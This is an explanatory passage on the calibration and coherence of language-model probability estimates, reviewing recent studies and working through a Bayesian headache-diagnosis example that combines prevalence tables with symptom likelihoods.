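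In tests on a model with 7 billion parameters, the calibration error on trivia questions was 0.03 with RLCR and 0.37 with ordinary training, while accuracy was almost the same (62.1% and 63.0%). On six other sets of questions that the model hadn't trained on, the error was 0.21 with RLCR and 0.46 with ordinary training. The error on those sets was 0.40 before any reinforcement learning, so ordinary training had made calibration worse.

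RLCR does little to train a model to give accurate very small probabilities, because its squared-error penalty, the Brier score, hardly changes when the model overstates them. The logarithmic score is more sensitive, but it encourages deliberately wrong answers when the model can choose what to answer. That problem would disappear if the researchers fixed the list of diseases in advance and trained only the probabilities.

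### Training models to give several answers

RLCR trains a model to give one answer with a confidence. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) extended it to lists in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*. The model writes several different answers, each with a confidence, and the reward is the number of correct answers minus the average squared error of the confidences.

Researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 25,000 patients from DDXPlus, a dataset in which each patient has a set of plausible diagnoses, and had it list three diagnoses per patient. The lists contained 0.77 correct diagnoses on average. A model trained to give one answer at a time found an average of 0.65 different correct diagnoses in three attempts and used almost three times as much text. But the first diagnosis on the list was correct 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model. Both models' confidence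 in their leading diagnosis was very well calibrated, with calibration errors of 0.01 and 0.02.

A diagnosis counted as correct, however, if it was in the dataset's set of plausible diagnoses. A well-calibrated 40% therefore means that 40% of such diagnoses belong in the set, whereas a patient would assume it means that 40% of such patients have the disease. A rare but dangerous disease could correctly receive 90% on this scale.

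The model also tended to make its confidences add up to 100%, even when they shouldn't have. In one example it gave tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%, which leaves no probability for any other disease. The habit was most harmful on difficult trivia questions with only one right answer. The lists contained that answer less than 30% of the time, so the confidences should usually have added up to much less than 100%. The calibration error for the leading answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for the single-answer model. Puri and colleagues found that training didn't remove the habit. Giving the model a line for "something else" might remove it, since "None of the above" helped in experiments by Wang and colleagues.

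### Probabilities that don't add up

If exactly one of three labels applies to a case, the probabilities of the three labels must add up to 100%. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested whether models' probabilities do this, asking about each label separately for 160 items, such as pairs of sentences where the second either follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The probabilities from Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, added up to 114% on average. For Qwen3.8-27B, an openly available model, the label probabilities were taken from its internal probabilities for "yes" and "no", and they added up to 71%.

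The method affects the result as much as the model does. When the researchers had Qwen write its probabilities instead, the three labels averaged about 34% each, for a total of about 103%. The probability that a label applies and the probability that it doesn't should also add up to 100%, but the written probabilities missed that total by an average of 12 percentage points. Qwen's internal probabilities missed it by 29 points and Jev's by 6. In 196 of 480 pairs, the internal probabilities favoured "no" as the answer both to whether a label applied and to whether it didn't.

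Jev's total of 1.14 resembles the human tendency to give separate possibilities probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, had already found human-like inconsistencies in GPT-4 and three other models. They attribute these inconsistencies to a pull towards 50%, like the one in the model of human judgment in which people imagine a small number of cases. Larger models were less inconsistent, but none of the four was fully coherent.

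Dividing each figure by the total always corrects the sum, but it leaves the ratios between the figures unchanged, so it can't correct their relative weights. In Li and colleagues' test, Jev overstated the labels by an average of 4.7 points each. The table shows the effect of overstating each of three possible causes of a symptom by exactly that much.

| | True probability | Stated probability | After rescaling |
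|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | 90% | 94.7% | 83.0% |
| Less common cause | 9.9% | 14.6% | 12.8% |
| Rare cause | 0.1% | 4.8% | 4.2% |
| Total | 100% | 114.1% | 100% |

Rescaling leaves the common cause only 20 times as likely as the rare one, when it should be 900 times as likely. The rare cause's probability is still 42 times too high, and the common cause's probability is now less accurate. In the actual test, rescaling did not bring Jev's separate answers closer to the ones it gave when all three labels were options in a single question. They differed by 9.1 points before rescaling and 9.6 points after.

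Some of these systems also can't express very low probabilities. Jev's "yes" probabilities were all between 1% and 99%, so it would give a brain tumour with a true probability of 0.01% a probability of at least 1%. Qwen's 960 written answers used only eight different values, and 70% of the answers were either 5% or 95%.

### Grouping the options differently

The way a question groups the possibilities can also change a model's answers, much as it does with people. In *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A*, Noh, Hong and Kang (2026) tested models that give a probability for each option in multiple-choice questions about images. For one image, a model gave a 98% probability that a guitar was to the upper left of a dog. When the researchers merged that option with another to make "upper left or bottom right", the probability fell to 31%.

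Over 3,427 merged options, the smallest model gave probabilities that averaged 11.5 points below the sum of the parts. In 31% of cases, it rated the merged option at least 5 points below its most likely part, which is impossible if the probabilities are coherent, because the merged option is true whenever any of its parts is. The largest model, with about 30 times as many parameters, still fell short of the sum by 5.4 points. A kind of average of the parts predicted the merged probability better than their sum did, much as people sometimes average likelihoods they should add.

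If text models behave similarly, a list that puts "tumour, bleed or infection" on one line would understate their combined probability, and giving each disease its own line would raise the total. Training on correct answers didn't fix the problem in Noh and colleagues' tests. Training the smallest model on versions of the same question with the options merged, split and reordered cut the average disagreement between differently grouped versions from 14.8 to 5.8 points and raised accuracy from 61% to 67%.

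### Asking for several estimates

People can sometimes improve a guess by making a second one and averaging the two. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested a similar idea on models by asking for five estimates at once, each with a weight, and calculating the weighted average.

Some of the questions were textbook base rate problems, like the earlier one about a positive test result. The models answered these almost perfectly when asked for a single number. Asking for five estimates raised the average error by about 1 point for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.6 points for the small model Qwen3-8B, and slightly lowered it for GPT-6.1 Sol.

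In other tasks the effect also depended on the model. Models were told that an outcome had happened and then asked how likely it was, so the right answer was 100%. Asking for five estimates increased the average error by about 11 points for gpt-oss-120b and reduced it by about 4 for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

The instructions mattered more when the base rates were part of a story. In a small pilot with four problems, GPT-4o-mini's average error was 10.9 points when it gave a single estimate and 19.3 points when it gave five. The error fell to 7.3 points when the model gave one estimate first and then five in ascending order, and to 6.4 points when the instructions told the model to focus on updating the starting probability. A later experiment measured the effect of requesting weights separately from the effect of using them. Requesting weights raised the error by 2.75 points, while using them in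 place of a simple average changed it by 0.05 points. The extra task of producing weights, rather than the averaging method, seems to have increased the error.

### Supplying base rates from outside

A user can describe the population to a model instead of relying on the model's own estimate of how common diseases are. Fukushima, Kurokawa and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of prior probability information on large language model performance*, tested this with 322 quiz cases from a radiology journal. They described the setting to Claude 3.5 Sonnet but gave it no numerical probabilities, despite the paper's title. The model gave one main diagnosis and two alternatives for each case.

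| What the instructions said | Correct diagnosis among the three |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the setting | 64.9% |
| Quiz cases, where rare diseases are more likely | 70.2% |
| A primary care clinic | 59.9% |

Both differences from the first row were statistically significant. Fukushima and colleagues describe the primary care result as a decline in performance, which it was on these cases, but a model should shift towards common diseases if the patient really is in a primary care clinic. Describing the setting moved the model's answers in the right direction, but the experiment can't show whether they moved far enough, because the model gave no probabilities.

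A more thorough solution is to have a language model read the patient's description and propose possible diseases, then have ordinary software apply Bayes' rule using the prevalence of each disease from a table. *Uncertainty Reasoning with Large Language Models for Explainable Disease Diagnosis* (2026) describes such a system, which scores how well each disease fits the patient's symptoms and then looks up its prevalence for the patient's age, sex and region.

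The model has to supply the likelihood. If it supplies the probability of the disease instead, that figure may already reflect how common the disease is, and multiplying it by the prevalence would count the base rate twice.

Separating the two jobs doesn't guarantee that the system uses base rates. In *MoBayes* (2026), a language model handles the conversation and a separate program calculates the probabilities. The combination was about equally accurate on common and rare diseases, while the language model alone did much worse on rare ones. The developers attribute this partly to tables that link symptoms to diseases without regard to how common the diseases are. A likelihood table can leave out prevalence, but unless the program adds it separately, it will treat a one-in-a-million disease as a serious alternative to a cold whenever the symptoms fit both.

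### From a bare list to a weighted list

We can use this division of work to turn the earlier list of headache causes into a weighted list for one patient, an adult with a headache and nausea. We start with the mostly illustrative figures from the earlier weighted list, which covers 10,000 people with a headache. We also assume the share of people with each cause who have nausea. A real system would take these shares from clinical studies or, failing that, from the model. We assume that every headache has exactly one cause.

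| Cause | People out of 10,000 | Share with nausea | People with nausea | Probability for this patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Migraine | 2,000 | 70% | 1,400 | 67% |
| Tension headache | 4,500 | 5% | 225 | 11% |
| Dehydration | 800 | 15% | 120 | 6% |
| Caffeine withdrawal | 400 | 20% | 80 | 4% |
| Lack of sleep | 600 | 5% | 30 | 1.4% |
| Sinus infection | 300 | 5% | 15 | 0.7% |
| Carbon monoxide poisoning | 5 | 50% | 2.5 | 0.12% |
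| Brain tumour | 1 | 40% | 0.4 | 0.02% |
| Something else | 1,394 | 15% | 209 | 10% |
| Total | 10,000 | | 2,082 | 100% |

Each number in the fourth column is the product of the two before it, and dividing it by the total of 2,082 gives the probability. Nausea moves migraine from second place to first and doubles the probability of a brain tumour, but a tumour is still very unlikely.

A likelihood can't exceed 100%, so the prevalence table limits how far the model can overstate the probability of a rare disease. Even if the model wrongly set the likelihood of nausea with a brain tumour at 100%, the tumour's probability would rise only to 0.05%. An error in the prevalence table could have a larger effect. If the table listed tumours in 1 in 1,000 people with a headache instead of 1 in 10,000, the probability would be 0.19%, just below the 0.2% threshold for testing used earlier.

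The "something else" line is the least certain because nobody can look up how often an unnamed group of diseases causes nausea. Doubling its share from 15% to 30% would raise its probability from 10% to 18% and lower migraine's to 61%, but barely change the figures for the rare diseases. If the model later proposes another cause, the people who have it must be subtracted from the 1,394 in that line to avoid counting them twice.

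The calculation can continue as the patient answers questions. At 0.12%, the probability of carbon monoxide poisoning is still below the threshold for a test, but asking whether anyone else at home has a headache takes almost no effort. The earlier assumption was that 80% of people with the poisoning and 5% of everyone else would say yes. If the answer doesn't depend on nausea once the cause is known, a yes multiplies the odds by 16 and raises the probability to about 1.9%, which is high enough to make the test worthwhile.
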